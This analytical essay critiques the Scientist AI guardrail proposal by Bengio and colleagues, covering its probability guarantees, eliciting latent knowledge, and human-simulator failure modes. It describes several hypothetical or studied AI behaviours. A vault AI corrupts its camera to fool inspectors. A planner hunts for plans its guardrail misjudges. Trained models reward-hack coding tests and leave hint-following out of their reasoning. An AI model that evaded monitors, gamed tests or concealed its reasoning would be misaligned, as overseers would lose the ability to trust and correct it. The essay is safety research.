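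All of this assumes that the classifier accepts only true statements. The slides describe a classifier trained only on positive examples, and one that accepted every statement would get all of those right. Adding the negations as examples to reject rules that out. But these are negations of statements that somebody has verified, so whether the classifier rejects a falsehood that nobody has checked depends entirely on how it generalises.

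### Turning a risk into a definite statement

Most questions a guardrail has to answer are about risks. Nobody can deduce whether a plan will injure a guard next month. An honest answer might be a 7% chance, but the three-way classifier would output only "unknown".

Bengio's solution is to ask about the probability instead. The statement "The posterior probability that the plan injures a guard is between 0.05 and 0.10" is definitely true or false, because the prior, the data and the query together fix *Pₙ* as a number. With enough computation, someone could check whether that number lies in the interval. This works even for things that nobody can observe, such as whether a visitor intends to steal the diamond.

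In practice, the system would use *Q* with a safety margin. If *Q* is within δ of *Pₙ*, then

ℓ + δ < *Q*(*y* | *x*) < *h* − δ implies ℓ < *Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) < *h*

With δ = 0.01, a *Q* between 0.06 and 0.09 is enough to conclude that *Pₙ* is between 0.05 and 0.10. But this conclusion requires knowing how large δ is, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work.

The new statement also describes *Pₙ* rather than the guard. If the prior favours the wrong meanings, *Pₙ* itself matches a human simulator's answers. The system could then truthfully report that "the posterior probability that the diamond is gone is below 0.01" on a night when the diamond is gone.

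### Confident where the posterior is not

The July paper makes the claim about trust precise by defining a property called epistemic caution, which compares *Q* with *Pₙ* rather than with the truth. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if *Q* is above 1 − ρ/2 while *Pₙ* is below 1 − ρ, or if *Q* is below ρ/2 while *Pₙ* is above ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a query fails if *Q* is above 0.95 while *Pₙ* is below 0.9, or if *Q* is below 0.05 while *Pₙ* is above 0.1.

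| *Q* | *Pₙ* | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No, *Pₙ* is above 0.9 |
| 0.94 | 0.10 | No, *Q* is below 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | No, *Q* is unsure |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | No, *Pₙ* is below 0.1 |

The fourth row shows what Bengio means by withholding. A Predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would never fail, so epistemic caution is only useful in a system that also gives confident answers fairly often.

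Suppose a guardrail's query is whether a plan will kill someone. In the last row, *Q* understates that risk by a factor of 90 without counting as a failure. An owner who won't accept a risk of one in a thousand needs caution at ρ = 0.001, where *Q* fails if it is below 0.0005 while *Pₙ* is above 0.001. Bengio and colleagues want caution at every ρ, but smaller values of ρ require *Q* to match *Pₙ* much more closely.

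A series of Predictors is cautious at level ρ if the share of queries that are failures shrinks to zero as training continues. This share is over λₙ, the distribution of queries the system receives once people are using it.

### What the proof assumes

Proposition 4.14 says that the Scientist AI has this property. At ρ = 0.1, its short proof goes as follows.

1. In every failure, *Q* and *Pₙ* differ by more than 0.05.
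2. By Assumption 4.13, there is a tolerance δₜ that shrinks to zero as training continues, and the share of queries on which *Q* and *Pₙ* differ by more than δₜ also shrinks to zero.
3. Once δₜ is below 0.05, every failure is one of those queries, so the share of failures shrinks to zero too.

For example, if *Q* and *Pₙ* differ by more than 0.05 on only 200 queries in a million, there can be at most 200 failures.

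The proof is valid, but it relies almost entirely on Assumption 4.13, under which *Q* ends up close to *Pₙ* on almost every query. It follows almost immediately that *Q* is rarely confident where *Pₙ* isn't. The same three steps also show that *Q* is rarely unsure where *Pₙ* is confident. The assumption therefore makes both errors rare, so the proposition doesn't support the asymmetry between withholding and lying. That asymmetry would matter during the long stretch before *Q* gets close to *Pₙ*, but the proposition doesn't show which error is more common then.

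According to the paper, *Q* should get close to *Pₙ* because *Pₙ* is the only minimum of *J*, but that doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

Proposition 4.16, which is closer to the nested sets in Bengio's slides, relies on the same convergence. It covers statements whose truth follows from the data, meaning that the prior, given the data, assigns them a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The proposition is that, for these statements, the classifier's error rate approaches that of the ideal posterior as data and computation increase. Theorems and program outputs are the intended cases. The diamond's location on a night when nobody measured it doesn't qualify, because causal models that fit the records equally well imply different locations.

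### A rule that fits every verified example

Every verified statement has passed some check, such as a proof, a measurement or an inspection. A classifier that accepts true statements will accept all the verified examples and reject their negations, but so will one that accepts whatever would pass the check.

If the check never passes a falsehood, the second rule is harmless. A system that learned to accept whatever a proof checker would accept would say nothing about unprovable truths, but it wouldn't assert falsehoods. This is Bengio's worst case, and he seems to be right in mathematics, but people can fool most checks in other fields.

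Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred flaws in the SmartVault's camera software. Suppose inspectors check for signs of all hundred after a night's footage, record "nobody tampered with the camera" as a verified fact if they find none, and have been correct every time so far. One night, the AI that runs the vault exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, and corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous.

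All hundred checks come back clear. A system that learned to accept what is true still answers that someone or something tampered with the camera, but one that learned to accept what would pass the check answers that nobody did. The second system is a version of the previous section's simulator of a careful expert. It has no reason to say "unknown", because an inspector with a hundred clear results would be confident, so it confidently states a falsehood.

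A learner could avoid this by not choosing between the two rules. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) describes a classical "reliable learner", which guarantees some of its predictions. The guaranteed predictions are always correct if certain assumptions hold, such as that the right rule is among the candidates. Such a learner can keep every candidate rule that fits the examples and guarantee an answer only when they all agree. On the night of the transistor attack, the two rules disagree, so this learner would stay silent, as Bengio hopes.

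However, a learner can be reliable by never guaranteeing anything. The Scientist AI's prior gives some weight to every causal model it can express as a program. For almost any unverified claim about the world, some program that fits the data will disagree with the others. If the system answered only when all the programs that fit the data agreed, it would hardly ever answer.

A Bayesian posterior takes a weighted average instead, so it does give answers. How often it would stay silent in cases like this depends on the weights. Suppose the truth rule gives a 1% chance that nobody tampered with the camera and the checking rule gives 99.9%. If the checking rule has weight *w*, the answer is

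0.999*w* + 0.01(1 − *w*)

This is above 0.95 once *w* is above about 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. Both rules fit the records equally well, so these odds depend only on the prior. If each extra bit of length halves a rule's prior probability, the checking rule only has to be 4.3 bits shorter than the truth rule for the system to answer confidently that nobody tampered with the camera. If the truth rule is at least 4.6 bits shorter, the system confidently reports tampering. It says "unknown" only when the rules' lengths differ by less than about 4.5 bits.

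That range is narrow compared with Christiano's illustration, in which the lengths of honest answering and human simulation differed by 9,000 bits. His figures were invented, and a prior that penalised length less severely would leave more room for doubt. Still, with the kind of prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest, the system seems more likely to be confidently right or confidently wrong about the attack than to stay silent.

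### When a planner chooses the questions

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some exceptions would remain even if *Q* came close to *Pₙ* on almost every query and *Pₙ* had the right meanings. They compare these exceptions to the failure of a well-established scientific theory when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested. Rare exceptions matter little to a user who asks ordinary questions, but a planner that searches for plans the guardrail will approve may seek them out.

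Suppose a planner considers a million plans for a difficult goal. Ten achieve it safely, 10,000 achieve it by some harmful shortcut, and the rest are harmless but don't work. The guardrail approves all the harmless plans and catches 99.9% of the harmful ones, so it makes only ten mistakes in a million judgements. But the planner selects only from plans that work and that the guardrail approves. There are twenty of these, and ten are harmful. If the harmful ones also score better on the planner's goal, the planner will pick one of them.

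λₙ may already include the planner's queries, since the paper defines it by how queries arise in use. Assumption 4.13 would then require *Q* to become accurate even on plans that the planner selects because *Q* is wrong about them. That is a much stronger assumption, especially since further training changes *Q*'s mistakes and therefore which plans the planner picks. *Conservative classifiers*, which analyzes a similarly cautious system, acknowledges both limits. Its guarantee covers a single distribution of cases, and the analysis fails if the system's policy affects which cases come up later.

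Bengio similarly told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find proposed actions that the guardrail misjudges, as people do when they "jailbreak" a chatbot. He said reinforcement learning could teach the agent to do this, particularly if it saw which of its earlier proposals the guardrail had rejected. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. The July paper leaves adversarial queries out of scope.

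### What margins and abstention cover

Bengio and colleagues propose wide safety margins to allow for approximation errors. If *Q* were within 0.02 of *Pₙ* on every query, and the owner wanted to reject any plan with a risk above 5% under *Pₙ*, the guardrail could reject every plan that *Q* put above 3%. No riskier plan would then get through, however long the planner searched. But under Assumption 4.13, *Q* is sure to be close to *Pₙ* only on most queries, and the planner is looking for the others. A margin also doesn't help if *Pₙ* has learned the checking rule, since *Q* can then match *Pₙ* exactly and still be wrong about the camera.

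Abstention is meant for queries that the system knows it can't answer reliably. In the interview, Bengio says that the Scientist AI would estimate how far to trust each of its probabilities and reject a question when that trust was low. In the example above, if this caught nine of the ten harmful plans that got through, and none of the safe ones, the harmful share of the remaining plans would fall from one in two to one in eleven. That is a real improvement. However, the estimate of trust has errors of its own, and a planner that keeps searching may find a plan on which both estimates are wrong. (Bengio says that his mathematical guarantee doesn't formally need these estimates. It comes from a separate argument about how rarely training would produce a system capable of serious harm.)

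Abstention works against an adversary in some settings. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an abstaining algorithm with guarantees that hold even when an adversary chooses the test examples. The algorithm needs those examples, without their labels, before it answers. A guardrail could perhaps meet this requirement by collecting a batch of plans before approving any. But the guarantees also require the candidate rules to come from a family too limited to fit every possible labelling of a large set of examples, and a prior over all programs isn't limited in this way.

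Bengio's other reply is to train the planner and the guardrail as one network, so that the planner doesn't push hard into areas where the guardrail is uncertain. This could work for an agent that LawZero builds itself. It doesn't help the guardrail that LawZero plans to release first, because LawZero wouldn't control how other developers train their agents.

Relying on abstention also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and that situations where withholding is itself risky need separate treatment. If the vault caught fire with a guard inside, a system that wasn't confident enough to approve unlocking the door would leave him there.

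## What happens to knowledge the system cannot put into words?

So far, every fact the vault's owner wanted could be stated in a plain sentence, such as "the diamond is gone". A neural network can also rely on knowledge that matches no ordinary word. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts a model uses and the concepts people ask about. Christiano and colleagues treat mismatches as a core part of ELK, though they couldn't say whether finding the right correspondence between the two sets of concepts made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

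### Variables without names

In Christiano and colleagues' standard example, people think about solid objects and flowing liquids, while an AI might think only about atoms and empty space. They find this picture useful but don't expect the split to be so clean in practice. An AI's concepts could also be broader than ours. It might make long-term forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, where people wouldn't recognise the model's variables as abstractions of any kind. In 2021 they could already cite large language models, in which researchers recognised some internal structures but not many others.

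A network's internal variables may not match human concepts, because the training loss depends only on its forecasts. Suppose the vault has a lamp and a window, and the footage depends only on the total light. A network that stores the total can forecast the footage perfectly without a variable for the lamp. If the owner asks whether the lamp is on, the network has no belief about it to report, so an honest answer would express uncertainty. ELK is about a different case, in which the network keeps track of the lamp but spreads that information over thousands of numbers, each of which also encodes other things. A direct reporter then has to combine those numbers to work out whether the lamp is on.

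Christiano and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem in a proposal called imitative generalization. Developers would search for the change to a person's Bayes net that most improved her forecasts, and she would then use the improved net to label scenes. But the best net might not include the concepts "diamond" and "robber". She could then forecast the footage extremely well but would have no way to label anything else. They still hope that people could work out afterwards how the new net corresponds to their own concepts. If aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code, we might find everyday objects in it within a few years, even if discovering the code through science would have taken tens of thousands.

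### Two routes to an answer

The Scientist AI uses sentences as latent variables, but its Predictor still computes their probabilities from unnamed internal features, so a mismatch is possible.

The system can answer by the direct route, a single pass through the network, or by the explained route, which averages over the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues compare these routes to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. They think direct answers may be incoherent, and brittle in unfamiliar situations. But they write *Q*(*y* | *x*) for both kinds of answer, so their accuracy claims don't depend on which route the system took.

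The explained route also relies on the network at every step. With a single latent statement *z*, the average is

*Q*(*z* | *x*) × *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*) + *Q*(not *z* | *x*) × *Q*(*y* | *x*, not *z*)

Each factor can be a direct answer to a smaller question. The context *x* also appears in every factor, so anything the network detects in *x* can affect the final answer without appearing in *z*.

Bengio and colleagues concede that ELK remains unsolved for knowledge that no statement expresses. They also accept that the network's hidden layers may contain deductions that its outputs never reveal. Such hidden deductions don't violate epistemic caution, which only restricts confident answers.

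For practical purposes, knowledge can't be put into words when stating it would take far too much text. Human statements can include computer code as well as English, so in principle they can express almost anything, even a network's entire calculation written as a program. But the Predictor accepts only queries of limited length, and a program with a billion numbers in it wouldn't help the vault's owner.

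LawZero could force everything into words by hiding *x* from the last step, so that the answer depended only on the latents the Explainer managed to state. This may take a lot of computation if, as in the AlphaFold comparison, explaining something takes much more than learning to predict it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future biology that consists of large networks that predict well but that nobody understands. They also want any solution to ELK to need only slightly more computation than an ordinary system, and a system that had to explain everything might need much more.

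Allowing direct answers avoids that drawback but leaves some knowledge unstated. This matters less than it seems, because unstated knowledge can still affect the probability. If features that nobody can name make a plan look dangerous, the Predictor can report a 30% risk of injury, and a guardrail can reject the plan without an explanation of the danger.

### What a coherence penalty can catch

Bengio and colleagues expect *J* to penalise a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion, because they think such a rationale must violate the rules of probability. To test this, suppose the direct answer is that a plan has a 30% chance of injuring a guard, and the Explainer produces one latent statement, that the safety sensor on the vault's steel door works.

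| Explanation | Chance the sensor works | Injury risk if it works | Injury risk if it doesn't | Explained answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50% | 5% | 55% | 30% |
| Contradictory | 90% | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Idle | 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The contradictory explanation gives 4%, which conflicts with the direct answer of 30%, so a coherence penalty would catch it. The penalty wouldn't catch the idle explanation, in which the sensor makes no difference but all the numbers are consistent, because irrelevant statements don't violate the rules of probability.

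The owner could spot an idle explanation herself by comparing the two injury risks. She could also learn from an explanation that accounts for only a little of the risk. If the risk were 28% with a working sensor and 48% with a broken one, the average would again be 30%, and she would know that most of the danger came from something else. A low risk is harder to judge. If the system reported 2% and gave numbers attributing the low risk entirely to the sensor, she would probably accept that. But the network might have reached 2% from unrelated features and then produced sensor numbers to match.

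Coherence constrains the numbers a system outputs, but many different calculations can produce the same numbers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a more demanding check. Testers change the factors in the prompt that were described as decisive in the model's reasoning, then see whether its answer changes as the reasoning implies. The owner could submit the same plan with the sensor disconnected. This would test the factor named in the explanation, but she would have to guess at any factor left out of it before she could test it.

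### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models already produce something like the Explainer's statements when they write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before answering. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) studies whether the information behind an answer passes through this text or goes straight from the prompt to the answer. It requires faithful reasoning to contain enough to determine the answer, to include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and to change the answer when the reasoning is changed.

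In one experiment, researchers added hints to difficult science questions and kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's effect. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. In the other 45.7%, a reader of DeepSeek's reasoning would not have learned what changed its answer.

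Jia and colleagues also studied how training affects this. They rewarded a small model for correct answers to arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned the guess in its reasoning. In another task, models had to repair faulty code and earned rewards for passing visible tests. They learned to write tables of the expected outputs, and passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never revealed that they were doing this.

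The most successful remedy let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters. In the code task, the models still cheated, but their reasoning revealed it much more often. Jia and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics without any hints, and tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training. When it followed one, its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, this became rarer as training went on. The remedy did not make the model less accurate on problems without hints.

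This is encouraging for LawZero, because the Predictor also has a direct route and an explained one, and here a change to training moved information onto the explained route with no measured loss of accuracy. But these were fairly small language models that wrote free text and earned rewards for their answers, whereas the Scientist AI would attach probabilities to separate statements and train on a different objective. More importantly, every hint was text that the model could easily have repeated. The experiments show that stated reasoning can omit something easy to say, but they don't test knowledge that has no short description, which testers couldn't plant as simply as they planted a professor's guess.

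The difficulty of the question probably matters too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If this also holds for the Explainer, its statements should be most informative when one pass of the network isn't enough, as with the proof sketch that raised a conjecture's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. When the network can answer in one pass, the statements may contribute little to the answer.

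### What it costs to put everything into words

Researchers have built systems that do close the direct route. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025), one language model read a student's past answers and wrote a summary of what the student knew. A second model saw only the summary and predicted whether the student would get new questions right. The paper compares these predictions with those of a model given the full history. One dataset contained simulated students, each with set skills and misconceptions, and another came from real students on the Eedi learning platform. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

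| Model | Simulated, full history | Simulated, summary only | Real, full history | Real, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 87 | 71 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 80 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81 | 78 | 67 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 79 | 58 | 62 |

Using only a summary lowered the three GPT models' scores by between zero and about six points. Longer summaries narrowed the gap for GPT-4o, which would be expected if some of the knowledge takes more words to express.

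Accuracy alone can hide what a summary loses. Gemma was more accurate when it predicted from the summary than when it predicted directly, but the summary made it worse at ranking questions the student got right above those the student got wrong. Berthon and van der Schaar report this ranking ability for each open model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The summary reduced Gemma's score from 0.96 to 0.85 on the simulated students and from 0.71 to 0.64 on the real ones. Gemma's direct predictions probably leaned too far towards one verdict, which lowered its accuracy even though it had more information to work with.

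GPT-4o predicted 98% of the simulated students' answers correctly when given a correct description of each student, compared with 80% when it used a summary it had written itself. A written description could therefore contain nearly all the relevant knowledge, but GPT-4o failed to produce one. The researchers had built these students from a short list of skills and misconceptions, so a short description had to exist. We can't assume that one exists for what a large network has learned about transistors.

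A similar problem arises in image classification. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as whiskers and a tail, and then uses only those to decide that a picture shows a cat. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) notes that the choice of concepts limits such a model's accuracy. Some designers therefore add a side channel that carries extra, unnamed information to the final step, much like the Predictor's direct route. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that part of the prediction then does not depend on concepts people can understand.

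A network limited to human concepts can lose very little accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that adds concepts where accuracy requires them. The method matched an ordinary network on most of six image datasets, did better on a flower dataset, and came within two percentage points on the others. But people defined the categories in these datasets, so it isn't surprising that human concepts were enough to tell them apart. The results are weak evidence about subjects where a network has learned something people haven't.

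High accuracy doesn't prove that the knowledge went into the words, either. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), bottleneck models whose "concepts" are random words still score far above chance, because the numbers attached to the words carry information unrelated to the words' meanings. The Scientist AI would face the same risk if LawZero closed the direct route. Ten latent statements, each with a probability rounded to two decimal places, can carry about 66 bits, and training would favour using those bits for whatever improved the forecast. Pressure to put everything into sentences could therefore weaken the sentences' ordinary meanings, which semantic anchoring is supposed to protect.

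Another option is to represent unnamed knowledge separately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model that represents text partly through a library of named concepts and partly through unnamed ones that it learns in training. It has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Using five times as many brought no measurable gain, but this doesn't show how much a model with none would lose. This kind of design would at least let developers measure how much an answer depended on unnamed concepts.

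A guardrail could also compute both the direct and the explained answer, and reject a plan if either gave a high risk. In the example with the contradictory explanation, it would act on the 30%, not the 4%. This would catch dangers that the network can detect but the Explainer can't describe, as long as the network's knowledge affects its direct answer. That might not happen in the transistor attack, where the network could use an unnamed feature to forecast the corrupted footage, yet answer "did anyone tamper with the camera?" as a careful inspector would. Both answers would then give a low risk, and the guardrail would approve the plan.

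## Could the system be safe even if it simulates humans?

If a Predictor answers as a careful inspector would, it can approve a harmful plan that no inspector would understand. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless argue that their safety guarantees "do not require ELK to be solved in full". They worry mainly about a Predictor that has a hidden goal and gives sensible explanations while steering people towards harm. To get serious harm past the guardrail, it would have to give many wrong answers that fit together, and they argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor. But a human simulator's wrong answers might fit together even without a hidden goal.

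### What the guardrail compares

The designers first name a harm, *H*. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely *H* is if the answer goes out (*p*₁) and if it doesn't (*p*₀). It then calculates the rise in log-odds:

ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

If an answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, the Scaffold withholds it. With α = 0.69, it withholds any answer that would at least roughly double the odds of harm. For example, it withholds an answer that moves the risk from 1% to 2%, which raises the log-odds by 0.70, but releases one that moves the risk from 1% to 1.5%, which raises them by 0.41.

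A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of *H* by 0.1 could together raise them by 10, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The paper therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if, according to the posterior *Pₙ*, running it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answers. Even a Predictor identical to *Pₙ* might exceed this limit through many individually acceptable answers, so the paper separately assumes that such a Predictor stays within it.

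### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Training is partly random, for instance in the network's starting parameters, so the same procedure can produce different Predictors. Theorem 5.26 limits the chance that the Predictor is dangerous at any given step of training:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms refer to *loss bands*, groups of Predictors with nearly equal loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when Predictors are randomly initialised, before any training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one in a billion randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common within a band, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

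The bound follows from the definitions of C_bad and R_shell. At each step, the Predictor falls into some band, and in every band the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance at that step is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

The theorem is reassuring only if C_bad and R_shell are both small. It formally requires only that C_bad be finite, but if C_bad were a billion in the example above, the bound would be 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Experimenters could show that R_shell isn't small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

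### Ten thousand separate mistakes

In his November 2025 talk, Bengio used the board game Go to explain why dangerous Predictors should be rare. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good and a player makes about 100 moves. A player choosing moves at random then has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of playing a winning game. Bengio proposed using the logarithm of such a number, here about 664 bits, to measure how agentic a system is. He argued that strongly agentic Predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of all Predictors.

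The July paper applies similar reasoning to a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were healthy at the start. To cause it, the chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, with the guardrail wrongly judging reply after reply to be safe. Suppose there are 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, and 1% of the Predictors in a band misjudge any given one. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that misjudged all 10,000 would be

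0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues offer this example, including the 1% figure, only to give a sense of scale. They note that the theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent. R_shell is the actual share of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors are related.

### One cause for all the errors

The same 1% error rate can give a very different result if the same Predictors are wrong every time. Suppose that 1% of the Predictors in a band judge harm as a human would, and that the other 99% make no mistakes. If a human would find every one of the chatbot's replies kind and harmless, that 1% misjudges all 10,000 replies. R_shell is then at least 0.01, and the theorem can't give a bound below 1%.

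A real human wouldn't miss every bad reply. If the simulated human had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be only about 1 in 22,000. But the chatbot probably doesn't need every reply to get through. If nine-tenths would be enough, blocking about ten of the 10,000 wouldn't prevent the harm.

Something other than human simulation could also be the common cause. A Predictor that gives the same risk whether or not a reply goes out always reports a rise of zero. If the guardrail applied its log-odds rule to the chatbot's replies using this Predictor's estimates, it would approve all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting Predictors near 50% on every query could help, because missing a harm requires a very low estimate of its risk. That reasoning holds for a guardrail that rejects any reply with a high risk, but not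 for one that only compares the risks with and without the reply. Adding a limit on the risk itself would solve this problem, though it wouldn't catch a human simulator, which would report a low risk in both cases.

Similarly, a strong Go player finds a hundred good moves through one skill, not a hundred separate strokes of luck. Bengio could answer that players acquire this skill by trying to win, while the Scientist AI's training never rewards harm. But that training does reward skill at predicting people.

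### What training rewards

The argument that C_bad is small relies on *consequence-invariance*, the rule that training must never reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Formally, if we swap futures that are equally likely under the prior, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecasts influence which way it goes. A consequence-invariant Predictor that pulled the number towards 5 from one side would also have to pull it towards −5 from the other, so it couldn't steer the number to 5 from every starting point.

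This removes one reason training might produce a Predictor that steers the world, but it doesn't change whether simulating humans is the easier way to fit the records. A human simulator can also pass the swapping test. People have no more reason than *Pₙ* to expect one of two equally likely coin flips over the other, so their predicted answers can be just as symmetric.

Suppose training raises the share of simulators within a band from 1% to 50%, a 50-fold increase. C_bad is then at least 50, even though training has not rewarded any consequence. Bengio and colleagues say any remaining link between danger and what the optimiser can detect is accidental, and they expect such links to be weak. The link could be strong for a human simulator, because the model of people that helps it forecast speech also makes it miss what people miss.

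R_shell might be large even before training changes anything. Most random Predictors forecast very badly, but the bands that matter late in training contain the rare ones that forecast well. If random initialisation favours simple functions, and simulating people is a simpler way to forecast well, many Predictors in those bands could be human simulators. We can't tell how many by counting all the ways to make 10,000 separate errors.

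(Experimenters could estimate this in a small artificial world where they know every fact and the simulated speakers share a blind spot. They could train thousands of small Predictors and count how many adopt it. The result might not carry over to a large system, but it would be more informative than assuming independence.)

### Do the paper's replies cover this case?

The paper's reply on ELK describes coordinated errors as "high-loss" behaviour. *J* gives some weight to questions about harm, so a simulator that disagrees with *Pₙ* on them should have a positive loss, but it could be tiny. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of the weight, and the simulator is wrong on one in a thousand of them, where it gives a risk of 0.1% and *Pₙ* gives 99%. If *J* measures loss as the extra bits due to wrong answers, each of these errors has a loss of about 9.8 bits, but the average over all queries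 is only 0.0001 bits. Answering 51% where *Pₙ* gives 50% has a loss of about 0.0003 bits. A Predictor that made this small error on every query would have a higher loss than the simulator, yet might never miss a serious danger.

Remark B.4 partly covers this. The paper's appendix estimates how rare dangerous Predictors would be if errors fell evenly in all directions. Suppose a Predictor can err in a million directions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. On average, 1% of its total squared error lies in those directions, and by the appendix's formula the chance that 2% or more does is below 1 in 10⁸⁴⁹. According to Remark B.4, this kind of estimate is weaker if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which the Predictor can change a lot while its loss barely changes. A shift towards human answers could well be one of these, since people and *Pₙ* agree on most questions. The remark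 includes the condition that harmful errors must not line up with the largest flat directions, but doesn't show that this condition holds.

Appendix C.4 comes closest to discussing human simulation. It classes any Predictor with a "systematic semantic collapse" that favours the harm as dangerous. It then says that these Predictors must be rare within the relevant bands and that training must not favour them. Both conditions are premises of the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to believe them.

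According to the appendix, a Predictor would also struggle to stay consistent across paraphrases and logical implications while steering towards harm. That may be true of a Predictor with a hidden plan, but a human simulator doesn't steer towards anything, and a mistaken human view can be perfectly consistent. The appendix does leave open one cause, "inadequate semantic coverage", which by definition describes a confident human simulator.

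The paper also excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement for general readers, calls these "one-off honest mistakes" and says the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. It isn't obvious that the exclusion applies to a human simulator. Its errors are uncoordinated, but they aren't one-off, because the same blind spot affects every user.

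The formal definition of a dangerous Predictor doesn't refer to goals or honesty. If *Pₙ* predicts the harm and the simulator doesn't, the simulator can count as dangerous. The theorem then applies, but its bound may be too large to be useful. For that case, Appendix A of the paper gives a simpler fallback argument that the simulator's errors disappear once the Predictor is close enough to *Pₙ*. This argument depends on the same assumed convergence as epistemic caution.

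The fallback doesn't help if the prior has given *Pₙ* itself the wrong meanings, because a Predictor that copied *Pₙ* would then pass as safe. *Pₙ* would also easily meet the assumption that it stays within A_safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't establish whether *Pₙ* recognises the relevant hazards.

The replies therefore don't rule out a harmful human simulator, although such a system might still be fairly safe for many purposes. It could check every chatbot reply as carefully as a good clinician would, without getting tired or wanting to avoid being shut down. That would be valuable wherever clinicians can recognise the harm. It would protect much less against an AI whose plans no human can evaluate.

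Even the modest benefit depends on which human behaviour the Predictor copies. Simulating what a clinician sincerely believes would be useful, but a simulator that answered with what people say might also reproduce a company's assurances about its own product, along with the motives behind them.

### Outside criticism

Much of the outside criticism concerns earlier versions of the proposal. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, examines a guardrail from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2025 conference paper by Bengio and others. The guardrail estimates an action's risk under several plausible theories of the world and rejects the action if the most pessimistic estimate is too high. With high probability, the true risk is no higher than that estimate, provided the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior probability.

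The post accepts the proof but objects to this condition. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory is missing, and checking that it is present would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which the post calls "a restatement of the safety problem". Theorem 5.26 has a related problem because it measures harm by *Pₙ*. If *Pₙ* is wrong about the world, the bound can still hold without limiting the harm that actually occurs.

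The older guardrail has one advantage against human simulation, which is that it can act on a high risk estimate even when the theory behind it has little weight. Suppose one theory interprets a question about harm as intended and gives a 99% risk, while another predicts what a human would say and gives 0.1%. If the second has 99% of the weight, the average is about 1%. The older guardrail would act on the 99%, as long as the first theory had enough weight to count as plausible. If the second theory were thousands of bits simpler, the first would probably have far too little. The theories also have to assign probabilities to the same well-defined harm. According to the post, the 2025 paper leaves open how to ensure this when people describe the harm in ordinary language.

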